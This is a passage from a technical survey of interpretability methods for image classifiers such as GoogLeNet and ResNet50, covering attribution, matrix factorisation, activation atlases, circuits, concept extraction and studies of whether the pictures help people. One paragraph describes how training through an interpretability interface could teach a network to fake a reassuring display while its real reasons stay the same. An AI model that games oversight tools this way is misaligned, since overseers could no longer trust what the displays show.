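Attribution can also target an activation in a later layer, instead of a class logit, to estimate the effect of one hidden unit on another. For example, this could show which channels of mixed4a contributed to the floppy-ear channel of mixed4d on this photograph.

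### Attribution by position and by channel

A full list of attributions for the 103,488 neurons in mixed4d is too long to read, so "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" sums them in two ways. Spatial attribution adds the attributions of all channels at each position, giving 196 numbers that form a coarse map of the photograph. Channel attribution adds the attributions at all positions for each channel, giving 528 numbers, each with a picture attached.

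Suppose that the invented example has a second position on the puppy's muzzle. These are the attributions to "Labrador retriever":

| Channel | Ear border | Muzzle | Channel attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Whiskers | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Spatial attribution | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Spatial attribution gives the ear border a score of 2.0, which hides the fact that the whiskers channel counted against the Labrador there. Channel attribution gives the whiskers channel a score of zero, although it mattered at both positions.

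Cancellation like this is common in real networks. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the network's top class, and summed the positive and negative contributions separately. In the earlier layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this correlation weakened towards the output. Net channel totals are therefore least trustworthy in early layers, and keeping separate positive and negative totals avoids part of the problem.

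When we lay a spatial attribution map over the photograph, we also assume that the activations at each position describe the part of the image beneath it. Herdt and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of their own maps. It is less safe in higher layers, where each neuron receives input from a large part of the image.

Maps from hidden layers can still show things that maps from either end of a network do not. Herdt and colleagues tested this on a network that marks tumours in tissue scans. A map at the input highlighted edges and noise, and a map at the last convolutional layer highlighted the whole tumour, which the network's output had already marked. A map at an earlier hidden layer highlighted individual cell nuclei, which showed which kinds of cell supported the prediction. The researchers got these clear maps only after removing noise from the gradient.

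### Correcting the noise from max pooling

GoogLeNet's spatial maps need a correction too, because max pooling sends the entire gradient to the largest activation in each window. The researchers replaced this rule with one that divides the gradient among the activations in proportion to their size. Take a window with activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0 that receives a gradient of 1.6:

| Activation in the window | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
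|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient under the true rule | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient under the relaxed rule | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Attribution under the true rule | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution under the relaxed rule | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The attribution spreads over three neighbouring positions instead of landing on one. The researchers also cancelled the regular checkerboard in the gradient.

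However, the relaxed gradient is no longer the gradient of the network under study. Raising the second activation from 3 to 3.2 would not change this window's output, yet that position now receives an attribution of 1.8. The total attribution also falls from 6.4 to 5.2.

Herdt and colleagues had the same problem with strided convolutions. Besides the trained replacement layers described earlier, they tried a training-free correction that shifts each strided layer's gradient by one pixel in each direction and averages the four versions. In an early stage of ResNet50, this lowered the total variation of the gradient map from 2.66 to 1.44, compared with 1.99 for the trained replacements. Total variation measures only how smooth a map is, and they warn that it is unclear how faithful the smoother map is to the original network.

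In another experiment, they also changed the forward pass, so that the averaged gradient became the true gradient of a modified network. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 73.0% and ResNet34's from 73.3% to 53.3%, so ResNet34's smooth gradient is the true gradient of a much worse classifier. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on GoogLeNet's relaxed pooling rule. A cautious reader would compare the Labrador maps with maps from the uncorrected gradient and rely on broad regions that appear in both.

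### Neuron groups

We would like to know that floppy-ear detectors responded to a particular ear and that this raised the Labrador score. Neither positions nor channels are ideal units for explaining this. The individual neurons contain the information, but there are too many of them. Many neurons' activations rise and fall together, so a few groups can represent most of the neurons.

To find the groups, the program first flattens the 14 by 14 by 528 array into a table $M$ with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to the original:

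$$M \approx SC, \qquad S \geq 0,\; C \geq 0.$$

For six groups, $S$ has 196 rows and six columns, and $C$ has six rows and 528 columns. Each group has one column of $S$, which gives its strength at each position, and one row of $C$, which gives how much of each channel it contains. Together, the two tables hold 4,344 numbers in place of the original 103,488. The method is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) because it allows no negative entries in either table. This suits activations that have passed through a rectifier, since they are never negative.

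A small invented layer with four positions and three channels shows what the restriction does:

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two groups reproduce it exactly. The first, which we might call the puppy group, combines floppy ear and fur in a 3 to 1 ratio, with strengths of 2, 1, 0 and 0 at the four positions. The second, which we might call the kitten group, combines fur and whiskers in a 1 to 2 ratio, with strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 0. Both groups include the fur channel, which would be impossible if each channel could belong to only one group.

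If we allow negative numbers, other pairs work too. For example, one group could combine the three channels in amounts 3, 2 and 2, and appear at each of the first three positions. The other could combine them in amounts 3, 0 and −2, and be added at position 1 and subtracted at position 3. The product is the same, but the floppy-ear value of 0 at position 3 now comes from adding 3 and subtracting 3, and neither group corresponds to an animal. Without negative numbers, the puppy and kitten groups are the only pair that works, apart from changes of scale. The researchers report that, in their experience, NMF groups seem more independent and meaningful than unrestricted ones, although they represent the activations less efficiently.

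Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, measured this trade-off. They compared NMF with principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative numbers, and with K-means clustering, which assigns each set of activations to a single group. They used the penultimate layer of three networks and 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for ResNet50, with lower numbers better in both columns:

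| Method | Reconstruction error | Instability across subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.08 |

NMF reconstructed the activations almost as well as PCA and found much more consistent groups. This result supports the 2018 choice of NMF only indirectly, because the test fitted groups to many images of a class rather than to one photograph.

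A group is a direction, so the optimiser can make a picture of it from its row of $C$. Because attribution uses a linear approximation, the attribution of a group is the sum of the attributions of its parts: multiply the group's share of each activation by the gradient there, and add up the results. For six groups in mixed4d on the photograph of the puppy and the kitten, numbered from left to right by where each is strongest, this gives:

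| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |

Groups 1 and 2 each favour the Labrador over the cat by more than 4. Group 3 lowers both scores, but it lowers the cat's more, so it also slightly favours the Labrador. Someone who saw only the Labrador column, however, would count group 3 as evidence against the Labrador. Group 4 raises both scores by nearly the same amount, so it hardly affects the choice between the two.

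The groups describe only this photograph. The strengths in $S$ refer to its positions, and the proportions in $C$ reflect which channels were active together in it. In the invented layer, whiskers never appear without fur, so the kitten group contains both. If another photograph has a position with whiskers at 5 and no fur, the nearest match from the old groups has whiskers at 4 and fur at 2, so it includes fur that is not there. Later methods such as CRAFT fit one set of directions to many images of a class, which allows comparisons between photographs.

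### What to factorise

NMF on the activations produces groups that account for what the network detected, whether or not it affected the decision. The researchers suggest factorising the gradient to find what would change the network's behaviour, and the attributions to find what caused its present behaviour. Three invented channels show the difference:

| Channel | Activation | Gradient, Labrador | Attribution |
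|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet texture | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Floppy ear | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Dog collar (none in the photograph) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Carpet would dominate groups built from the activations. The collar would be prominent in groups built from the gradient, because adding a collar would raise the Labrador score. Only the floppy ear would appear in groups built from the attributions. Standard NMF requires non-negative values, but gradients and attributions can be negative, so the program must first separate positive and negative values or use a modified method.

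Melander and colleagues later decomposed attributions across 50,000 photographs, using a sparse autoencoder instead of NMF. They trained one autoencoder on how much each ResNet-50 channel contributed to the top class, and another on the channels' activations. For each class, they took the learned combination that correlated best with it and switched off the strongest channels in that combination. When the combinations were learned from contributions rather than activations, switching off fewer channels was enough to destroy the network's ability to recognise the class. For "black widow", switching off 2% of the channels in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on others largely unaffected.

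Some of this advantage was to be expected because contributions, unlike activations, are calculated for the network's top class and so contain information about which class that was. The practical conclusion still holds, since anyone who wants to know which channels a decision depends on can also see the top class. The method also worked on a vision transformer, though less well than on convolutional networks.

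The program finds each layer's groups separately, so groups from different layers may not fit together. The 2018 article proposes splitting each lower-layer activation among the higher layer's groups, in proportion to the absolute size of its attribution to each, and then factorising the enlarged table. For example, an activation of 6 whose attributions to two higher groups are 2 and −1 becomes two entries of 4 and 2. This makes separate lower-layer groups more likely where the same channel has different effects in different places. The researchers were not confident that this was the best way to make groups compatible.

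### Whether attribution can be trusted

All of these numbers depend on the attribution formula, and by 2018 several researchers had argued that attribution methods were unreliable. Attribution is difficult partly because a score may depend on combinations of units, and then there is no clearly right way to divide the credit among them.

Suppose that a later unit needs both a floppy ear and a snout, and that its activation is the smaller of the two inputs. A network with rectifiers can compute this, because $\min(a,b) = b - \max(b-a,\,0)$. Let the ear be $a = 3$ and the snout $b = 2$, so the output is 2:

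| Method | Credit to the ear | Credit to the snout |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 2 |
| Raise the ear from 0 to 3, then the snout from 0 to 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Raise the snout first, then the ear | 2 | 0 |
| Raise both together in proportion | 0 | 2 |
| Remove one input and measure the fall in the output | 2 | 2 |

The second and third rows differ only in the order the inputs arrive, which is what critics mean when they call attribution path-dependent. Activation times gradient assigns no credit to the ear, even though the output would be zero without it. If the ear's activation fell from 3 to 1.9, all the credit would move from the snout to the ear. Such sudden switches help explain why attributions can vary sharply between nearly identical images.

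The fourth row uses Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method defines attribution relative to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The credits then add up to the change in the output. Using a single path does not remove the interaction, and in this example the ear still gets no credit.

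The researchers replied that how serious the problem is depends on how far apart the layers are. The mapping between adjacent layers is essentially linear, so they considered attribution there reliable. If a unit computes $2a - b$ before its rectifier, then $a = 3$ and $b = 2$ contribute 6 and −2 whatever order they are added in. The rectifier complicates this only slightly: removing $a$ would lower the unit's final output from 4 to 0, a fall of 4 instead of 6. For layers further apart, they reported from experience that attributing the output to high-level features gave much more consistent results than attributing it to the input. They concluded that path-dependence was not a dominating concern, but gave no measurements.

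Later measurements support the general trend. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, each from a different class that the network had recognised with at least 99% confidence. They then attributed the score for one class and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on that class's photograph. At the input, activation times gradient scored little better than the 25% that evenly spread attribution would give. Its score rose steadily with depth in all seven convolutional networks, including GoogLeNet. At the final convolutional layer, the method did about as well as Grad-CAM, a widely used method designed for that layer.

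The improvement may come from the formula having less of the network to approximate at a deeper layer, as the researchers argued in 2018. But deeper activations also correspond more closely to whole objects, so many formulas would pick out the right photograph more often there. The test also checks only location, not whether the formula credited the right channels, which the channel attributions and neuron groups depend on.

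Fel and colleagues tested importance estimates for directions within a layer by removing NMF directions from ResNet50's activations in order of estimated importance and measuring how fast the class score fell. Across eight attribution methods, the estimates became more faithful towards the end of the network. In the penultimate layer, activation times gradient is provably optimal on this test and two related ones, because the logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so removing a direction changes the logit by exactly the amount the formula gives.

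The evidence is less favourable for middle layers. Melander and colleagues describe activation times gradient as prone to noisy fluctuations, and used Integrated Gradients with ten steps for their main analyses. Rao and colleagues found that blurring the attribution map considerably improved its location scores on VGG19, but did not systematically improve them on networks with batch normalisation, possibly because the normalisation scrambles the signs of individual contributions.

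Three more modules lie between mixed4d and GoogLeNet's class scores, so neither the argument about adjacent layers nor the proof for the penultimate layer covers the Labrador analysis. Its attributions are estimates that need checking. The 2018 article suggests displaying how much an attribution depends on the path, which could be done by computing it along several paths and showing the spread. A more direct check is to subtract group 1 from the activations of mixed4d and rerun the remaining layers. If the Labrador logit falls by about 3.75, the linear estimate was good for that group. A very different fall would suggest that group 1 interacts with other groups, or that the network behaves unusually because no photograph produces the altered activations.

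## Combining the building blocks into interfaces

The Labrador analysis combined feature visualisation, attribution and matrix factorisation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats such techniques as parts that designers can combine in many ways, and proposes a grammar for describing the combinations.

### The grammar of 2018

In this grammar, an interface is a union of elements, and a designer makes four choices for each element:

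- **Substrate:** which layer to show, and whether to break it into neurons, positions, channels or groups. The article calls these pieces atoms.
- **Content:** which numbers to show for the atoms, such as activations or attributions.
- **Style of presentation:** feature visualisation, or an ordinary chart such as a heat map.
- **Operations:** changes to the content, such as filtering it or projecting it onto another substrate.

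A semantic dictionary, for example, shows the activations of a layer's neurons as feature visualisations, sorted by size.

The article's opening figure helps a viewer compare two possible classes for one photograph. It has two elements:

| Element | Substrate | Content | Style | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Channels of mixed4d | Attribution to the two classes | Feature visualisation | Keep the channels that matter to these classes |
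| Location | Positions of one channel | Activations | Heat map over the photograph | Appears when the viewer points at the channel |

Changing the atoms from channels to positions produces a different interface. Each position has 1,000 attributions, one per class. The researchers used dimensionality reduction to compress these into a single saliency map that covers many classes.

The grammar can also help in designing an interface for a new question. Suppose that we ask which parts of the puppy-and-kitten photograph decided between "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", and whether the attributions are accurate enough to trust. The first part of the question calls for neuron groups as atoms, since they combine channels with locations. The second part needs content that the opening figure lacks, namely the measured effect of removing a group:

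| Element | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| What the group responds to | The group's direction | Feature visualisation |
| Where it is active | Strength at each position | Heat map |
| Predicted effect | Labrador attribution minus tiger cat attribution | Bar |
| Measured effect | Fall in the Labrador's lead when the group is subtracted and the later layers rerun | Second bar |

The published attributions give predicted bars of 4.26 for group 1 and −2.89 for group 6. If the measured bars were 4.0 and −0.6, the viewer could rely on the estimate for group 1 but would know that the linear approximation had failed for group 6. The grammar is useful for listing such options, but a designer can follow it and still display a misleading picture or a wrong attribution.

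### Activation atlases

Neuron groups and activation grids describe one photograph at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of everything a layer commonly represents. They built their atlases of GoogLeNet as follows:

1. Run a million random ImageNet training photographs through the network, and record the activations at one random position of each, avoiding the edges.
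2. Lay out these lists of activations on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar lists near each other.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the activations within each cell.
4. Optimise a picture for each average.
5. Average the attributions of the cell's activations to every class, and label the cell with the class it supports most.

Step 4 uses an unusual objective. For a target direction $v$ and the image's activations $h$, the optimiser maximises

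$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^n},$$

which is the usual dot product times the $n$th power of the cosine similarity. Suppose that $v = (1,0)$. An image with activations $(3,4)$ has a dot product of 3 and beats one with activations $(2,0)$, which has a dot product of 2. But the first image owes most of its activation to a channel that is not part of the target. With $n=1$, the scores become 1.8 and 2, so the purer image wins.

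In the atlas of layer mixed4c, animal heads lie near fur and legs, followed by bare ground, then beaches and water. Sand and water are separate patterns in this layer, and both support the class "sandbar". By layer mixed5b, they have merged into one pattern.

The researchers found errors by using the atlases to compare similar classes. One pattern that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" looked round, shiny and metallic, and its attributions also pointed strongly to "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be recognising air tanks with a locomotive detector. Another pattern favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" but supported "baseball" most of all, apparently because red stitching on a white ball resembles teeth in a pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark", and when they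 used a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

To test how general this was, they tried ten patches per comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two in five photographs, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it did more than cover up evidence for the original class. Patches optimised to fool a network work far more reliably, but people had predicted these mistakes from the pictures, which is good evidence that these pictures and attributions described something real in the network. That evidence does not extend to every picture in an atlas, since the researchers report that some comparisons reveal no such patch, and they tested only one network.

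Averaging can also create patterns that never occurred. If a cell contains activations of $(4,0)$ from one photograph and $(0,4)$ from another, its picture shows their average, $(2,2)$. The map depends on UMAP's settings and the grid size, and a path that looks smooth on the map may not be smooth in the original activation space. Carter and colleagues tried clustering the activations directly, but found the resulting pictures harder to interpret.

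### From attributions to weights

An atlas covers many photographs but does not show the connections between patterns. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies those connections and defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that link them.

The change from attribution to weights is small in mathematical terms. Before its rectifier, a unit computes $b + \sum_i w_i a_i$ from the activations $a_i$ of the layer below. The gradient with respect to $a_i$ is the weight $w_i$, so activation times gradient gives an attribution of $w_i a_i$. The attribution changes with the photograph, whereas the weight does not. These invented numbers describe two inputs to a curve detector:

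| Earlier detector | Weight | Activation on this photograph | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve in a similar orientation | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Curve in the opposite orientation | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The weights show that an opposite curve, if present, would suppress the detector, whereas the attributions would suggest that the second input is irrelevant.

GoogLeNet's curve detectors in mixed3b show this pattern. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an earlier curve detector to a later one. When the two have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along the curve, so the later detector responds to a short matching piece of curve at each point. Weights from detectors of opposite curves are negative. Many of these connections pass through an intermediate layer, so the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights, which ignores the rectifier between them.

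Feature visualisation is still important, since a weight means little until we know what it connects. But for the curve detectors it became one of seven kinds of evidence. The researchers also looked at dataset examples, drew artificial curves, rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and the next started, and examined the weights into and out of each unit. Finally, they set a curve detector's weights by hand, and the result closely matched the original.

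A larger circuit spans four layers and detects dogs' heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. These pathways inhibit each other, then join in units that respond to both directions. An optimised picture of one of these units could not have shown this arrangement.

Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to understand. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. In mixed4c, for example, one neuron detects cars from wheels below and windows above, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Circuits also cover only small parts of a network, but researchers can test the predictions they give by editing a weight and checking whether the network changes as expected.

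### Concepts shared by a class

Neuron groups have to be recomputed for every photograph. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, instead learned one set of groups, which they call concepts, for a whole class:

1. Collect the photographs that the network assigns to the class, including its mistakes.
2. Cut random crops from them, enlarge the crops, and record each crop's activations in one layer, averaged over positions.
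3. Factorise the resulting table with non-negative matrix factorisation, which gives each concept's direction and its amount in each crop.
4. Estimate how important each concept is to the class score.
5. Illustrate each concept with the crops that contain most of it and with a feature visualisation of its direction.
6. For a new photograph, keep the directions fixed, find the amounts that best reproduce its activations, and make a heat map for each concept.

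If a concept is hard to interpret, the user can take the 10% of crops where it is most present and factorise their activations in an earlier layer. In a test with 37 people who had no special knowledge of computer vision, this raised their accuracy at spotting a crop that did not belong from 61% to 67%. The gain was similar among 36 machine learning experts, but could easily have been due to chance.

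For step 4, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the remaining layers, and repeats this many times. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the output, $M_i$ is the concept's random multiplier and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other multipliers. The numerator measures how much the output still varies, on average, when only concept $i$ changes.

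The unit in the earlier example outputs the smaller of an ear activation of 3 and a snout activation of 2. Activation times gradient gave the ear no credit, but the Sobol indices are 0.47 for the ear and 0.70 for the snout. They add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction between ear and snout. Class scores fell faster when Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of Sobol index than when they used a gradient-based ranking. But the index has no sign, so a concept that strongly lowers the score also counts as important.

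CRAFT opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that ResNet50 labelled "shovel". A conventional heat map showed only which parts of the image influenced the label. The two most influential concepts CRAFT found looked like dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they clear snow. These concepts could explain the mistake, although people named them by looking at the image crops.

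### Editing features and translating them into words

*SALVE* (December 2025) adds editing to the combination. After checking its SAE features with optimised pictures and heat maps, it changes the weights of the final classification layer. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from activation $j$ to class $i$, and $c_j$ the feature's contribution to that activation in the autoencoder. To suppress the feature, the method replaces the weight with

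$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\;1-\alpha|c_j|),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. To enhance the feature, the minus becomes a plus.

For example, a class with weights of 2 and 1 on two activations that both equal 3 has a score of 9. If the feature contributes 0.5 and −0.4 to these activations, then at $\alpha = 1$ the weights fall to 1 and 0.6, and the score falls to 4.8. The second weight shrinks even though the feature lowers that activation, because the formula uses only the size of each contribution, not its sign. The edit can therefore weaken other features that use the same activations.

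*SALVE* measures how much a class relies on the feature by the value of $\alpha$ at which the score reaches zero. In this example, a linear estimate gives $9/4.2 \approx 2.1$, but the exact value is 2.5 because the first weight cannot fall below zero. The linear estimate worked reasonably well for ResNet-18 but poorly for a vision transformer.

On ten ImageNet classes, suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and barely affected the other classes. A feature for tower-like shapes was active on both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, which suggests that the network had other evidence for churches. A viewer could not have learned this from the optimised picture or the heat map alone.

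These results show that the features influence the classifier, but not that *SALVE*'s way of editing is better than others. Two comparison methods suppressed a class about as well, one of them by changing the activations while the network was running. As written, *SALVE*'s formula scales each activation's effect by the same factor for every class, so scaling the activations directly by those factors would produce the same scores. Its practical advantage is that the edited network needs no extra code. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, more features were shared between classes and edits had more side effects.

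Yamauchi and colleagues combined attribution, SAE features and MACO pictures, then used CLIP to choose the text that best matched each picture. This is the reduction to words that the 2018 article advised against. The system chooses from about 130 descriptions per class, most of them written by a language model given the class name. When a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, the chosen descriptions for "stick insect" included "slender antennae". That phrase may reflect what the network detected, or what a language model would write about any stick insect. For one turtle, the system chose "burrowing behavior", which a still photograph can hardly show.

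### What became of the 2018 proposals

The 2018 article proposed dataset examples as a new substrate. An interface could show which training photographs most influenced the "Labrador retriever" answer, which ones caused the floppy-ear detectors to fire, and which caused those detectors to support that answer. CRAFT's use of photographs is more limited, because its crops show where a concept is strong but not which training photographs led the network to use it. Identifying those photographs requires estimating how the network would differ if it had been trained without each one.

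The proposal to treat a network's parameters as a substrate has gone further. Olah and colleagues read the weights, and *SALVE* edits them. But the original idea was more ambitious. People would use an interface to judge how a network reaches its decisions, and training would then reward the right reasons as well as the right answers. *SALVE* edits a network after training and does not use people's judgements in this way.

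Comparing networks has proved harder. The article suggested following a network through training, or matching similar units in different networks. A year later, Carter and colleagues wrote that atlases of even slightly different networks were hard to compare. Similar patterns appear in unrelated places even in atlases of two layers of one network. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but called this evidence anecdotal. Yamauchi and colleagues compare networks through text descriptions. For a Bedlington terrier, the text for ResNet-50 and a ViT described the coat, while the text for a self-supervised transformer described the sheep-like face. However, two networks can receive the same description without having matching units.

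The article also warned about training a network through an interface. Most interpretability techniques are differentiable, so training can reward a network for producing a reassuring display. The network may then learn to change the display without changing the reasons for its decisions. For example, if training penalised any attribution to the ear, the ear-and-snout unit would incur no penalty at activations of 3 and 2, even though its output would fall to zero without the ear. A sensible precaution is to keep some tests out of training, such as removing the ear and measuring the output.

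### Whether the interfaces improve decisions

The 2018 article calls its interfaces speculative and includes no user study. Fel and colleagues did test CRAFT with people. Participants first studied photographs together with a classifier's answers and explanations, and then predicted its answers on new photographs without explanations. The table gives the average accuracy over three sessions, in per cent:

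| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Two kinds of leaf | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Best heat-map method for each task | 82.5 | 85.0 | 60.0 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their heat maps | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

CRAFT helped participants a lot on the first task, where they had to discover a bias in the classifier. On the leaf task, it was only about one point better than the best heat maps. On the fox task, where participants had to understand the classifier's more complex mistakes, those who saw CRAFT did worse than those who saw no explanation. No condition tested the optimised pictures separately, so we don't know how much they contributed to the benefit.

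Predicting a classifier's answers is also different from making better decisions with its help. Someone who knows that a classifier answers "wolf" whenever there is snow may learn when to distrust it, but the experiment did not measure whether people do. In a direct test, people would accept or reject the classifier's answers with and without the interface, and researchers would count the remaining errors. Neither *SALVE*'s accuracy measurements nor the automatic text scores of Yamauchi and colleagues can replace this test.

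## Testing whether the pictures help people

Several studies have measured how much optimised pictures help people, mostly by asking them to use the pictures to predict how a unit responds to new photographs.

### The standard experiment

The design that most later studies adapt comes from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. For one channel of GoogLeNet, a trial works as follows:

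1. The screen shows nine reference images that strongly activate the channel, and nine that activate it as little as possible.
2. Between them are two new photographs, called query images. One comes from the top of the channel's activation range on ImageNet and the other from the bottom.
3. The participant picks the query that seems to activate the channel more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
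4. The program reveals the correct answer.

The references are either photographs or synthetic pictures. The researchers made the synthetic pictures with the 2017 recipe, by raising or lowering the channel's average activation. Participants must choose even when unsure, so guessing scores 50%.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. With no references, they did little better than guessing. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic references, and felt surer of their answers. If we assume that a participant either knows the answer or guesses, a score of $s$ means that they knew it in a fraction $(s-0.5)/0.5$ of trials, which is 64% with synthetic references and 84% with photographs.

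A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of references:

| References | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

The second row shows results from a repeat of the first experiment. The score for photographs barely changed, but the score for synthetic pictures fell by ten points, which leaves the size of the gap uncertain, though not its direction. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Scores were also similar whether the researchers picked channels at random or for their readable pictures, which weakens the suspicion that published examples are unusually good.

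Natural references have an advantage here because the queries are photographs too. A participant can match a fish to other fish without working out whether the channel responds to scales, fins or water. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mainly need explanations of how networks behave on natural inputs. They add that supporters of synthetic pictures see freedom from the limits of photographs as a strength because it should show more precisely what a unit responds to, but the extra precision did not help on this task.

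### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Supporters of feature visualisation can reply that the task measures how well people predict a channel's response to natural images, whereas the pictures are meant to help people discover what causes that response. Someone who thinks a channel responds to birds on branches will usually pick the right photograph, even if the bird alone is enough to activate it.

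This reply implies that people who know what causes a unit's response should be able to predict what happens when part of the image is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on GoogLeNet in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a patch of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of the image. In one copy, the patch was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate the channel and were asked to choose the copy that activated it more.

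The study involved 323 crowd workers in all, with 50 in each of five conditions, and covered 18 channels from nine layers. Each participant saw only one kind of reference:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

All four kinds of reference helped a little, and the differences between them were not significant. Even without references, people scored 60%, probably because the photographs contain clues. A person could score 63% by always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, or by always choosing the copy whose patch covers the less varied region. If people who don't know the answer score 60%, a score of 67% means they learned the answer from the references in only about one trial in six.

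The result counts against the claim that synthetic pictures give people special insight into causes, but the test was not very sensitive. The blurred photographs kept only the most important region sharp, which showed participants the answer for those images, yet they helped no more than the other references. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd. The task, rather than the references, may therefore have kept scores low. For example, the patch covers about 16% of GoogLeNet's input, so a patch over a dog's eye may also hide much of its face. A participant who correctly believed that the channel responds to eyes would then do no better than one who believed it responds to faces.

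Carter and colleagues used a baseball to change a network's classification of a grey whale to a shark, which is some evidence that people can find causes with optimised pictures. However, they also had attributions to guide them, and nobody tried to make the same prediction from photographs alone. The method used to make the pictures also matters, since MACO pictures helped people on a similar occlusion task and the 2017 pictures did not. The supporters' reply is therefore a fair criticism of the first task, but it gets no support from the one study that compared synthetic pictures with photographs on an intervention.

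### Nine networks and harder photographs

Both these studies used only GoogLeNet. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the standard experiment on nine networks, from GoogLeNet to modern ones with over ten times as many weights. It sampled 84 units at random from each and collected 30 responses per unit for each kind of reference. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

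With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. They did worse with synthetic references on all seven networks where these were tested. The researchers left out the two vision transformers because they could not find a visualisation method they trusted for them. One existing method produces readable pictures, but they noticed that one of its steps adds so much noise that it amounts to a random search for activating images. Synthetic references worked significantly better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary one, as the earlier work on robust networks would suggest, but photographs were still far more helpful for the robust network.

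The choice of diversity weight may have put the synthetic pictures at a disadvantage. Settings that worked on GoogLeNet did not carry over to other networks, so the researchers searched for a weight for each unit. They took the largest they could find that still produced pictures that activated the unit at least as strongly as the top photographs did. This rule is consistent, but a large weight makes stray patterns from the diversity term more likely.

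The photographs in the standard task come from the extremes of each unit's range. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP, Zimmermann and colleagues also drew the queries from the 99th percentile of activations and from the corresponding position at the low end. This small change reduced accuracy almost to chance with synthetic pictures, and sharply with photographs. The researchers checked whether the most activating photographs formed a separate group, which would have made the harder task unfair, but found that activations tailed off smoothly. People who have seen a unit's most extreme images therefore know much less about its ordinary behaviour than the scores of 80% or 90% suggest.

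### Replacing the participants with a formula

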